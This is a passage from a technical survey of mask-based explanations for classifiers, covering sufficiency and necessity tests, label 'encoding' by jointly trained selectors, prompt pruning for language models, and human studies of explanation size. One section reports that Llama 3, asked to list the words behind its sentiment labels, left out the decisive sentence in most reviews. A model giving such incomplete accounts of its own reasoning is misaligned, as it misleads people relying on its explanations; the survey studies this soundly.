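The finding about errors didn't carry over. Misclassified images had *larger* masks on all 15 models, by an estimated 2.6 percentage points of the image's area after allowing for differences between models. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Carter and colleagues used ten classes and a fixed confidence threshold, whereas Kelly and colleagues used a thousand classes and accepted any confidence as long as the label still ranked first. Until somebody varies these separately, neither a small mask nor a large one is a dependable sign of an error.

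Kelly and colleagues offer two interpretations of very small masks. One is that the models are "myopic" and may have overfitted, which is close to the idea of overinterpretation. The other is that the models cope well with blank backgrounds, so they can still recognise an object when very little of it is left. Mask size can't show which interpretation is right, even though the first would count against a model and the second in its favour.

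In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a language model's prompt instead of masking an image. The model's task was to turn a request for Python code into numbered constraints and a logical formula. The prompt included 1,749 characters of worked examples, and they deleted pieces of these by delta debugging, the method behind DD-CAM. They kept a deletion only if the model still gave the same formulas on two test cases, and gave them again on a second run.

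Six older open-weight models could do without 65% of the characters in their prompts on average, from 38% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to 87% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The remaining text was mostly legible, unlike the dots left in CIFAR-10 images. The models needed the labels, constraints and formulas, but not most of the ordinary prose. Some models' shortened prompts also worked on other models, whereas the CIFAR-10 pixels transferred badly.

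This contrast comes from a single case study, and the task may account for much of it, since the surviving parts also determine the format of the answer. The larger models may have needed less of the examples because they could work out the rest of the task themselves, but they may still have used the longer examples when they had them.

### What removing the kept features adds

A necessity test starts from the full input and takes the kept features out. ERASER's comprehensiveness score measures the confidence lost by doing so:

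$$\text{comp}(S) = p(x) - p(x_{\bar S}; z),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside the mask and $p$ is the model's probability for the original label. If the film-review classifiers give probabilities of 1 and 0, deletion produces these values:

| Classifier | Mask | Sufficient? | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | superb | yes | 0 |
| Original | superb, funny | yes | 1 |
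| Separate rule for short texts | film | yes | 0 |
| Parity | superb | yes | 1 |

High comprehensiveness supports the second claim, that the model used something in the mask on the full input. It does not support the third, since the parity classifier also uses "funny" and "moving". When the mask is small, the removal test also uses inputs closer to ordinary ones than the sufficiency test does, because it removes, for example, 5% of an image instead of the other 95%. The holes can still distort the output.

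Low comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. It is 0 for "film", which had no effect on the full review, and 0 for "superb", which had "funny" as a backup. We can distinguish these cases by deleting "funny" first. Deleting "superb" then flips the original classifier's label. Deleting "film" never has any effect as long as at least five words remain.

Whether a feature is necessary also depends on which input we remove it from. Khadka and colleagues call every unit in their DD-CAM masks "provably necessary" because dropping any one of them changes the label, but they drop it after already removing everything outside the mask. By that standard, "superb" is necessary in the mask {superb}, even though the full review stays positive without it.

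Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, build a necessity test into their explanations of time-series classifiers. They want masks with a high probability of passing both tests under random fill-ins:

$$\text{PNS}(S) = \Pr\big[\,c(x_S; z) = c(x) \ \text{ and } \ c(x_{\bar S}; z) \neq c(x)\,\big].$$

Optimising this directly takes too much computation, so Ma and colleagues' method, TimePNS, works in two stages. It first learns a sufficient mask, along with a model of the hidden factors that generate the series. It then changes one hidden factor at a time, carries the effect forward to later time steps, rebuilds the series and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. The final mask favours the factors whose change lowers confidence the most. Ma and colleagues change hidden factors because cutting out a stretch of a recording can break its relation to the rest.

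In one example from an epilepsy dataset, the masks being compared each kept the top half of the time steps, and all of them preserved the prediction. Removing the steps kept by the mask from TimeX, an existing method, lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, so the other half of the series supported the prediction almost as well. The same test lowered confidence by 0.514 for TimeX++, a later version, and by 0.740 for TimePNS. This example covers a single recording, and masks that keep half the time steps are not small.

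A broader test on three datasets compared TimePNS with TimeX and TimeX++ by removing the time steps that only one method in each pair had ranked in its top quarter. Removing the steps that only TimePNS chose did more damage in five of the six comparisons. TimePNS should do well on this test because it is the only one of the three trained for necessity.

Ma and colleagues suggest that two parts of a heart recording can each be enough to preserve a diagnosis of a heart attack, yet masking the first changes the diagnosis and masking the second doesn't. This couldn't happen if sufficiency were monotone, because the second part would still support the diagnosis when the first was masked. The example works only if the rest of the recording counts against the diagnosis. The second part is then enough on a neutral background but not alongside the rest of the real recording, so it was sufficient only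 because the rest was masked.

### A scale between sufficiency and necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, treat both properties as matters of degree. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others are random, and let $f_\emptyset$ be its average output when everything is random. A mask is more sufficient the smaller the first of these gaps is, and more necessary the smaller the second is:

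$$\Delta_{\text{suf}} = |f(x) - f_S(x)|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}} = |f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset|.$$

"Necessary" here means that removing the mask leaves the model with no more than its average answer. This differs from the definition of a necessary feature used so far, which requires the label to change. The combined score is

$$\Delta = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}},$$

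and the search looks for the mask of limited size with the lowest score. Setting $\alpha = 1$ asks only for sufficiency and $\alpha = 0$ only for necessity. For values in between, a low score guarantees some of both. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the score is 0.1, neither gap can exceed 0.2.

The table applies the two gaps to the film review, with each removed word present half the time.

| Kept words | Original: $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ | Original: $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ | Parity: $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ | Parity: $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ |
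|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| superb, funny | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| superb, funny, moving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-word mask is fully sufficient but not necessary for the original classifier, and fully necessary but not sufficient for parity. Only the three-word mask is both fully sufficient and fully necessary for both classifiers. The combined score therefore identifies all the words that matter, but it requires a larger mask and still doesn't distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one.

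Bharti and colleagues found the same difference in size on brain scans. They explained the predictions of a network that detects bleeding, using scans with several separate bleeds. The sufficient masks marked one or two of the bleeds but never all, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every one. A doctor who saw only the sufficient mask might think the network had missed the other bleeds. Across 20 scans, popular attribution methods such as integrated gradients often gave sufficient masks, but none gave necessary ones.

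In one of these scans, masking every bleed lowered the network's output to about 0.64, which is also its output for an average scan. If the cut-off for reporting a bleed is 0.5, the label wouldn't change, so the mask would fail a test that requires a different label even though it is necessary by their definition.

Their second image experiment used a network that detects smiles. The sufficient mask covered only the mouth, and the necessary mask added mainly the dimples and eyes. To test whether the mouth was necessary, they removed it and had a generative model fill it in from the rest of the face. The model consistently generated a smile, so the network's output stayed the same and the mouth counted as unnecessary. When they instead removed the whole area covered by the necessary mask, half of the generated faces had no smile.

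The generative model may have caused the first of these results. Suppose the network uses only the mouth. With the mouth removed, the generative model would still draw a smiling one based on the dimples and narrowed eyes, and the network would still detect a smile. The mouth would then appear unnecessary, even though the network used nothing else. Filling the mouth region with a blur or an average face would help separate the network's reliance on the mouth from the generative model's ability to reconstruct it.

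## Can the choice of mask give away the answer?

Most of the masks so far explain a classifier that already exists. Other systems train two networks together: a *selector*, which reads the whole input and outputs a mask, and a *predictor*, which receives only the masked input and has to name the label. Lei and colleagues' generator and encoder work this way. If $s$ is the mask for input $x$, $y$ the true label and $m(x, s)$ the input with a fixed symbol in place of each dropped feature, training maximises the average of

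$$\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda |s|.$$

This formula doesn't require the kept features to be evidence for the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose the selector keeps only the first word of a negative text and only the last word of a positive one. For the ten-word film review it keeps "performance", which gives a sparsity of 0.9. The predictor can get every label right by checking which end of the text still has a word, so the mask passes if we test sufficiency with this predictor. But "performance" is no evidence that the film is good, and our original toy classifier would label that word alone negative.

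Passing the answer through which features are selected, instead of through their values, is called *encoding*. Yu and colleagues call the outcome "degeneration".

### One pixel is enough

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found encoding in two published methods, L2X and INVASE. L2X keeps a fixed number $k$ of features, while INVASE chooses the number for each input, with a penalty for each feature it keeps. With $k = 1$, L2X's predictor correctly classified 96.0% of MNIST's handwritten digits from a single pixel (a sparsity of 0.9987), compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image. The pixel's position can identify a digit that reliably, unlike its value, because there are 784 positions and only ten labels.

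Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards masks that give away the answer. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and larger masks incur larger penalties, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. In the proof, the selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the label. It reserves one feature for each class and keeps only the feature for the correct class, and the predictor learns which feature stands for which class. The predictions are then always correct, so a larger mask would only add to the penalty.

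The result is "at most one" because the empty mask can also stand for a class. With two equally common labels, a selector could keep one word for positive texts and none for negative ones, an average of half a word per text.

A similar argument works when the input leaves the label uncertain. The selector then needs a different mask for each set of label probabilities it passes on, and a 784-pixel image has 307,721 masks with at most two pixels.

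These results describe the best solution, which training may not find. INVASE, for example, kept mostly the same pixels for every digit. But the way researchers choose settings can also favour encoding. For each method, Jethani and colleagues took the smallest masks that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's. For L2X, this sensible way of looking for a minimal explanation selected the one-pixel code.

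Text systems show weaker signs of encoding. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a classifier to predict a system's decisions from the masks alone, without the words. For Lei and colleagues' method, the classifier was right 69% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on news articles with four labels, where guessing gives 25%. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern in the masks. Genuine evidence might tend to appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

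### Features that decide which rule applies

A reasonable-looking mask can also contain a hidden code. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means heart imaging is informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. If the selector keeps the heart image for one patient and the chest X-ray for another, the choice reveals the troponin result. The selector can then drop troponin and avoid the penalty for including it.

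Their second lemma generalises this. Suppose some features only determine which rule applies, and each rule uses a different set of other features. The best solution then omits the features that determine the rule, because the predictor can infer the rule from the set it receives. In three synthetic datasets, the sign of one number determined which of two formulas generated the label, so a correct explanation should always include that number. L2X included it for 24% to 62% of inputs, and INVASE included it for 38% to 47%.

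*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the rules don't even need different features. If only the sign of a number matters, the selector can keep the number when it is negative and drop it when it is positive, so a missing number means "positive". This predicts as well as always keeping the number but uses smaller masks, so it scores better on the training objective. When both signs are equally common, the feature is missing from half the masks. In the paper's experiments, INVASE kept such a feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

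### Testing masks with another predictor

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on inputs with random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2. These masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor has to learn from the feature values. EVAL-X then tests this predictor on inputs masked by the selector. Retraining on the selector's masks, as ROAR does, would let the predictor learn to infer the label from which features were kept.

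They also built REAL-X, which trains its own predictor on random masks and then uses that predictor to train the selector. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits.

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With EVAL-X as the predictor, L2X's accuracy drops to about that of always answering with the most common digit. REAL-X does much better, and on the three synthetic datasets it always keeps the number that determines which rule applies. Its accuracy still falls by seven points when EVAL-X replaces its own predictor, although both predictors learned from random masks. The selector may have learned some quirks of the predictor it was trained with.

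Ellinson and colleagues object that a predictor trained this way is rarely trained on very small masks. With 784 pixels, a random mask keeps 392 on average and almost always between 350 and 434, so a 20-pixel mask is out of distribution. They say this is likely why REAL-X's predictions are weaker when masks are small, but they didn't test it separately.

The objection also applies to EVAL-X. It hardly matters for L2X, since no predictor could identify digits reliably from the value of one pixel. INVASE's 50.3% is less certain, because some of its loss could come from the evaluator. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every possible mask of an 11-feature input. The scores were close, though L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset. But with so few features, training covers even the smallest masks. For larger inputs, it would help to train the evaluator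 on masks of the sizes being tested, as Hase and colleagues did for their models.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability of the label given the values of the kept features. The other also takes into account that the selector chose those features. An explanation method encodes if, for more than a negligible share of inputs,

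$$q(y \mid x_S,\ S \text{ was selected}) \ne q(y \mid x_S).$$

A method that always keeps the same features can't encode, because its choice never varies.

One of their examples has three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. Someone who sees only $a = 1$ should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7. If they also know that the selector shows $a$ only when $c = 1$, they can infer that $c = 1$ from the choice to show $a$, and the probability rises to 0.9.

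This example shows where EVAL-X can fail. Its score here is the average log-probability of the true label given the kept values, so higher is better. Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of mask adds, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The table uses their value, $\alpha = 20$.

| Kept features | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
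| always $c$ | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| always $a$ | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| $a$ if $c = 1$, otherwise $b$ | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| $a$ and $c$ if $c = 1$, otherwise $b$ and $c$ | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Without a size limit, EVAL-X correctly scores the last row highest. If the mask can keep only one feature, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation highest, because a one-feature mask that doesn't encode the answer can't show both the rule and the value it uses. A limit on mask size can therefore reintroduce encoding even when the evaluator has never learned a code.

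REAL-X's choice of mask gave away the answer when Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature. On simulated data, its choices matched the encoding rule for at least 80% of inputs. Puli and colleagues also tested it on images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X followed the encoding rule for every image in the dataset.

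Puli and colleagues prove that STRIPE-X ranks any non-encoding explanation above any encoding one if its weight is large enough, but the weight needed depends on the pair being compared, so 20 isn't always enough. They also warn that a large weight can unfairly penalise a non-encoding explanation if the added information is estimated badly.

One experiment used STRIPE-X to test explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. Each film review had the form "My day was … and the movie was …", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to name the sentiment and list every word it had based that choice on. For over 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest score that an explanation that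 doesn't encode the answer can get on this task. Nobody had trained a predictor together with Llama 3, so encoding can occur without joint training.

### Controlling the unselected text

Yu and colleagues address this by adding a third network that tries to predict the label from the dropped words. Training penalises the selector when this network succeeds. Keeping only the first or last word would leave almost the whole review for the third network to use, so the selector no longer benefits from using that choice as a code for the label.

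In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a beer cloudy and "pretty gross". A version without the third network kept only a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no". The full system kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

This control requires larger masks, because the selector also has to remove backup evidence. Even so, it can miss a feature that determines which rule applies. In the coin example, a selector that keeps $a$ when $c = 1$ leaves $b$ and $c$ behind, which give no information about the label. The third network can do no better than chance, so the encoding selector passes. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, which also judges a selection by what can be predicted from the rest, gives this encoding its best possible score.

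### Hiding the gaps

Ellinson and colleagues train the selector and predictor together but replace each dropped value with a random value of the same feature from the data, so the replacement looks like any other value. During training, each feature is a weighted mixture of its original value and the random one, which makes the system easier to train.

On the synthetic datasets where INVASE kept the feature that determined the rule in about 51% of cases, Ellinson and colleagues' method, Hide&Seek, kept it in a median of 100%. Drawing each value separately can produce unusual combinations, which a predictor might learn to recognise, but they found no sign of this even when the features were strongly correlated. On tasks built from credit-card records, Hide&Seek found more of the relevant features than INVASE whenever one feature determined the rule. On one task without such a feature, Hide&Seek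 found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them.

They also say that encoding becomes impossible in an ideal version with binary masks and fill-ins drawn from the true distribution given the kept features. They argue that the predictor's inputs would then have the same distribution as ordinary data, so it couldn't tell which values were replaced. This removes the signal in the gaps, but a selector can still encode the label by choosing which *values* to keep. Suppose an input consists of two independent coin flips, and the label is the second. The selector keeps the first flip when it equals the label and otherwise keeps nothing. With random flips in the gaps, the predictor's inputs look exactly like ordinary data, yet the first flip now matches the label 75% of the time, even though the two were originally independent.

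### Predicting first

An explanation can be false even when the kept words are good evidence for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector could choose a negative label because of "Iran" and then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then outputs "negative", apparently for a good reason. EVAL-X would probably score the mask well too, because "disappointed" does predict a negative label.

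Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose that the predictor first makes a prediction from the full text. The selector then picks words as evidence for that prediction, and the predictor checks that they support it. The selector can no longer make the prediction itself, and accuracy doesn't suffer, because the prediction comes first.

Predicting the label before choosing the mask helps prevent encoding only if the predictor doesn't adapt to the selector's masks. Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the label first and giving it to the selector. They warn that this makes codes easier to form when the predictor still learns from the selections, since the selector could keep a full stop for one label and a comma for the other.

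### Which masks are exposed?

Jointly trained selectors are the most at risk, because both networks can adapt to a shared code. Bassan and colleagues' SST is also at risk in principle, since one network learns both to select features and to predict from the masked input. With black fill-in, though, its masks kept about 186 pixels of each digit. A code would need only one, so training evidently hadn't found the code that uses the fewest pixels.

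A network trained later, on masks it didn't help choose, can also learn to infer the answer from which parts of the image were kept. This may have happened when Carter and colleagues retrained networks on 5% of each image.

A frozen classifier can't learn a code, whether the masks come from a search like SIS or a trained selector like LAX, but the masks can still meet Puli and colleagues' definition. The classifier described earlier applies the original film-review rule to texts of at least five words, but labels shorter texts positive only if they contain "film". Under deletion, a search for the smallest sufficient mask returns {film} for a positive review that contains the word, and the empty mask for a negative review, because the empty text is also labelled negative. Even if "film" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, the search selects it only in positive ones, so the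 classifier's behaviour on very short texts makes the selection give away the label.

How much the choice of mask can reveal about a frozen classifier's label depends on how sufficiency is defined. If the label must stay the same whatever values the dropped features take, the kept values already determine it, and the choice of mask adds no information. If the label must stay the same with probability at least 0.95 when the dropped features are filled in with realistic values drawn given the kept ones, knowing the choice of mask can raise that probability by at most 0.05. Testing with a single fixed baseline sets no such limit. A robustness check that allows only small changes to the dropped features also sets no such limit, because the dropped part of the input stays visible.

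## Do people understand a prediction better from a smaller mask?

The usual argument for small masks is that human working memory is limited. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in it, and researchers still cite him when they limit explanations to a few features. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites him to support explaining decisions such as loan refusals with one to three features. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey about object detectors, claims that a heatmap concentrated on few pixels gives the viewer less information to process and is more intuitive.

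But Miller's items are units that a person recognises, not individual features. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one at a time, but three to someone who recognises the American agencies. Similarly, 71 pixels of a handwritten digit might be one item if they form a stroke and dozens if they are scattered. A mask also stays on the screen, so people may not need to memorise it.

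Even if the argument is right, the benefit could take three forms. People might read a smaller mask faster, guess the model's output more accurately, or notice more of the model's mistakes. One benefit doesn't guarantee the others. For example, the mask {superb} is quick to read and makes "positive" easy to guess, but it wouldn't help anyone notice that our toy classifier also labels "hardly superb" positive.

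### Reading time

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested explanation size with lists of rules rather than masks. The rules described which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact would make a difference. The lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line ended in 2 or 5 possible outputs. Of the 300 people recruited for this part, 128 met the inclusion criteria, mainly by passing a set of practice questions.

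Each extra line added about 1.0 second to a correct answer in the food version and 1.2 seconds in the medical version, so correct answers took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. The paper's text describes the effect as significant only for food, but its table gives smaller p-values for medicine, so the two versions may be swapped in the text.

Newly defined concepts slowed people more, by about six seconds each. Naming a concept once and then using the name was 8 to 13 seconds slower than spelling out its conditions in every line, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. A shorter line can therefore take longer to use if the reader has to look up a definition elsewhere.

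### Guessing the model's output

Size had no significant effect on accuracy in these experiments. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people spent more time on long explanations instead of making more mistakes. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study of the same kind, estimated that length had a slightly negative effect on accuracy.

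*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2022) found a similar pattern with images. The features were named concepts such as "bed" or "stove", and each explanation added up the scores of the concepts in the image. Participants marked which concepts they could see, saw the resulting scores for four types of scene, and guessed which type the model had predicted. Each of the 125 participants saw one kind of explanation for ten images.

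| Concepts in the explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Model's output identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |

The last column is the accuracy people would get by always choosing the scene with the highest score, given the concepts they had marked. Shorter explanations saved a lot of time and made the concepts easier to recognise, but hardly changed this accuracy. A fourth group saw example images instead of concepts and reached 60.0% in 11.6 seconds.

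Participants didn't prefer the shortest option either. When Ramaswamy and colleagues showed them how many of the model's predictions each number of concepts could explain, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, and only 12% chose 4.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites this study as finding the highest accuracy with eight concepts, and presents it as an advantage of its own method that most of its explanations have eight or fewer. In the study, the eight-concept group was clearly better at recognising concepts, but it led by less than two percentage points at identifying the model's output. The standard deviations there were above 20 points, so that lead could easily be chance.

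### The shortest rationales

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested mask size most directly, in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* Their model, LimitedInk, trains a selector and a predictor together, as Lei and colleagues did. It controls length with the same kind of penalty on sorted mask values as Fong and colleagues' image masks, and a second penalty favours continuous phrases. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text (sparsities of 0.9 to 0.5).

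Participants saw only the rationales from 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden words so that participants couldn't infer the length of the review. Participants guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For comparison, other participants saw randomly chosen words from the same reviews. These selections had the same number of words and separate fragments as the rationales, because people should do better with more text even if the selection is useless.

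In total, 110 crowd workers completed 1,169 assignments, each with five different reviews, one at each rationale length. Nobody saw the same review twice, so they couldn't piece together the full text from several rationales.

When shown 10% of the text, people guessed correctly 61% of the time with LimitedInk's words and 63% with random words. They were also no more confident with LimitedInk's words. The table gives F1 scores for the longer rationales. F1 combines the share of "positive" guesses that were right with the share of positive reviews that people identified, and does the same for negative ones.

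| Text shown | Positive: LimitedInk | Positive: random | Negative: LimitedInk | Negative: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

LimitedInk's advantage over random words is small when 20% of the text is kept and largest at 40%, where Shen and colleagues say people's accuracy starts to level off. Earlier systems typically kept 10% to 30% of the text on the same dataset.

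I wouldn't conclude that the shortest rationales are worse than random words, because a two-point gap is well within chance with roughly 585 guesses in each group. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares the average label people chose, coded as 1 for positive and 2 for negative, not how often they were right.

The spread of those answers is also too large for a scale with two values. Participants had a third option, "empty input", and if it was coded as 0, the published figures imply that people chose it for about 16% of LimitedInk's shortest rationales and 4% of the random ones. Some of the shortest rationales may have contained nothing readable.

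The selector could also have caused the problem, because a tight limit on length may lead a jointly trained system to select words that only its own predictor can use. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the model classifies a review correctly from words that include "life-affirming" but not the "not" before it. A different method might select more useful words at the same sparsity. The study covers one method on one dataset, so 40% isn't a general recommendation.

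### Noticing mistakes

None of these experiments tests whether small masks help people catch a model's errors. Shen and colleagues used only correctly classified reviews, so a participant could do well by judging the film review without learning anything about the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the explanation, given the true concepts, agreed with the model's output. Lage and colleagues asked participants to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, not whether the rules were good.

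A more recent study comes closer. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) showed 50 people 30 images each, along with the concepts that various image classifiers had used. These concepts came from thresholded masks. Participants rated how likely it was that the model had classified the image correctly, from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). They call a model's average rating "trust".

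Sparsity was only moderately correlated with trust. The share of selected concepts that were present in the image had a correlation of 0.94 with trust. Clarity, the harmonic mean of sparsity, this share and the model's accuracy, had the highest correlation, at 0.97. When Panousis and Marcos controlled for Clarity, they detected no effect of sparsity on trust. Sparsity may still matter, because Clarity is partly calculated from it, and the published statistics imply that the regression had only about eight data points.

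Trust is also a poor measure of whether people catch errors. People tended to give lower ratings to the more accurate models, probably because some of these models had selected concepts that weren't in the image. The reported results don't include how often people gave low ratings to wrong predictions.

Small masks could either help or hinder understanding. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, which found that overly detailed explanations led clinicians to trust decision aids more but also to over-rely on them, while short explanations avoided over-reliance but reduced trust. But *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues' longer report, suggests that larger explanations might make people think more carefully. Testing this would require showing people correct and incorrect predictions with masks of several sizes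 and counting how many errors they catch.

### The same number of pixels can be easier or harder to read

Ten adjacent pixels and ten scattered ones have the same sparsity, but the adjacent ones may form a recognisable shape. This may be one reason people did so badly with Carter and colleagues' scattered 5% masks.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that gradient maps often break one large important patch into many small ones, so a viewer can't tell whether the model used the whole patch or some interaction between its parts. In tests with people, these maps were the least useful of the methods compared when a classifier relied on the photograph's background, but the most useful for a leaf classifier that seemed to rely on fine details such as veins and edges. The paper suggests this is because different methods suit features of different sizes, so a more compact map isn't always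 more helpful.

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure called Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C), which takes the positions of the pixels into account. The steps are:

1. Take the absolute value of every score and keep the highest-scoring 20% of pixels.
2. Link each kept pixel to its nearest kept neighbours (they use 500), and record the distances. There must be enough links to connect all the pixels.
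3. Find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length $L$ that still connects every kept pixel.
4. Draw the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the kept pixels, and measure its area $A$.
5. With $|S|$ kept pixels in an image of height $h$ and width $w$, compute

$$\text{MST-C} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}} \cdot \frac{|S|}{L} \cdot \sqrt{h^2 + w^2}.$$

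The first factor is high when the pixels occupy a small area, and the second is high when they are close to their neighbours. The last factor is the image's diagonal, which only rescales the result.

Suppose two masks each keep ten pixels of a 10 × 10 image, so both have a sparsity of 0.9. In the first mask, the pixels form two adjacent rows of five. In the second, the layout is the same but the distances between pixel centres are twice as long.

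| Mask | Hull area $A$ | Tree length $L$ | $1/\sqrt{A}$ | $\lvert S\rvert/L$ | MST-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 4 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 7.9 |
| Spread out | 16 | 18 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.0 |

Doubling the distances halves both factors, so the score falls to a quarter, while sparsity, the Gini index and entropy stay the same.

The formula behaves oddly for thin shapes. Ten adjacent pixels in a straight row have a hull with no area, and in such cases Mesgari and colleagues replace $\sqrt{A}$ with the image's diagonal. The row then scores 1.1, less than the spread-out mask. Moving the last pixel up by one step raises the score to 7.5. This is unlikely to matter when a mask keeps 20% of a photograph, but it makes MST-C a poor choice for very small masks.

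### Tests of the compactness measure

Mesgari and colleagues tested MST-C on 250 photographs with three networks. Grad-CAM's smooth blobs scored an average of 265 on one network and 198 on another, while the fine speckles from integrated gradients and SHAP averaged between 116 and 122. The published scores seem to include an extra factor of 100. Every mask kept the same share of pixels, so ordinary sparsity would have been 0.8 for all of them.

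MST-C correlated with existing measures of concentration, with a coefficient of up to 0.85, but sometimes gave different scores to maps that another measure scored alike. In one pair, the MST-C scores were 161 and 125, while "effective complexity", which counts the pixels with a non-negligible score, was 50,172 and 50,176. This example is only weak evidence for MST-C, because a 224 × 224 image has exactly 50,176 pixels, so effective complexity was at or near its maximum for both maps and could hardly have distinguished them. MST-C had no consistent correlation with tests of whether a map marks the right object or is faithful to the model.

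The threshold affected the scores, especially Grad-CAM's, but mostly didn't change how the methods ranked. A bigger concern is that blurring can raise the score. Grad-CAM typically computes its map on a 7 × 7 grid and enlarges it, so much of its compactness comes from its low resolution. When Mesgari and colleagues made another method's maps progressively coarser, MST-C peaked at 308, well past the point where they thought the maps looked best. They acknowledge that the score favours blobs, and that they haven't yet run a user study to check whether people find high-scoring maps easier to read.
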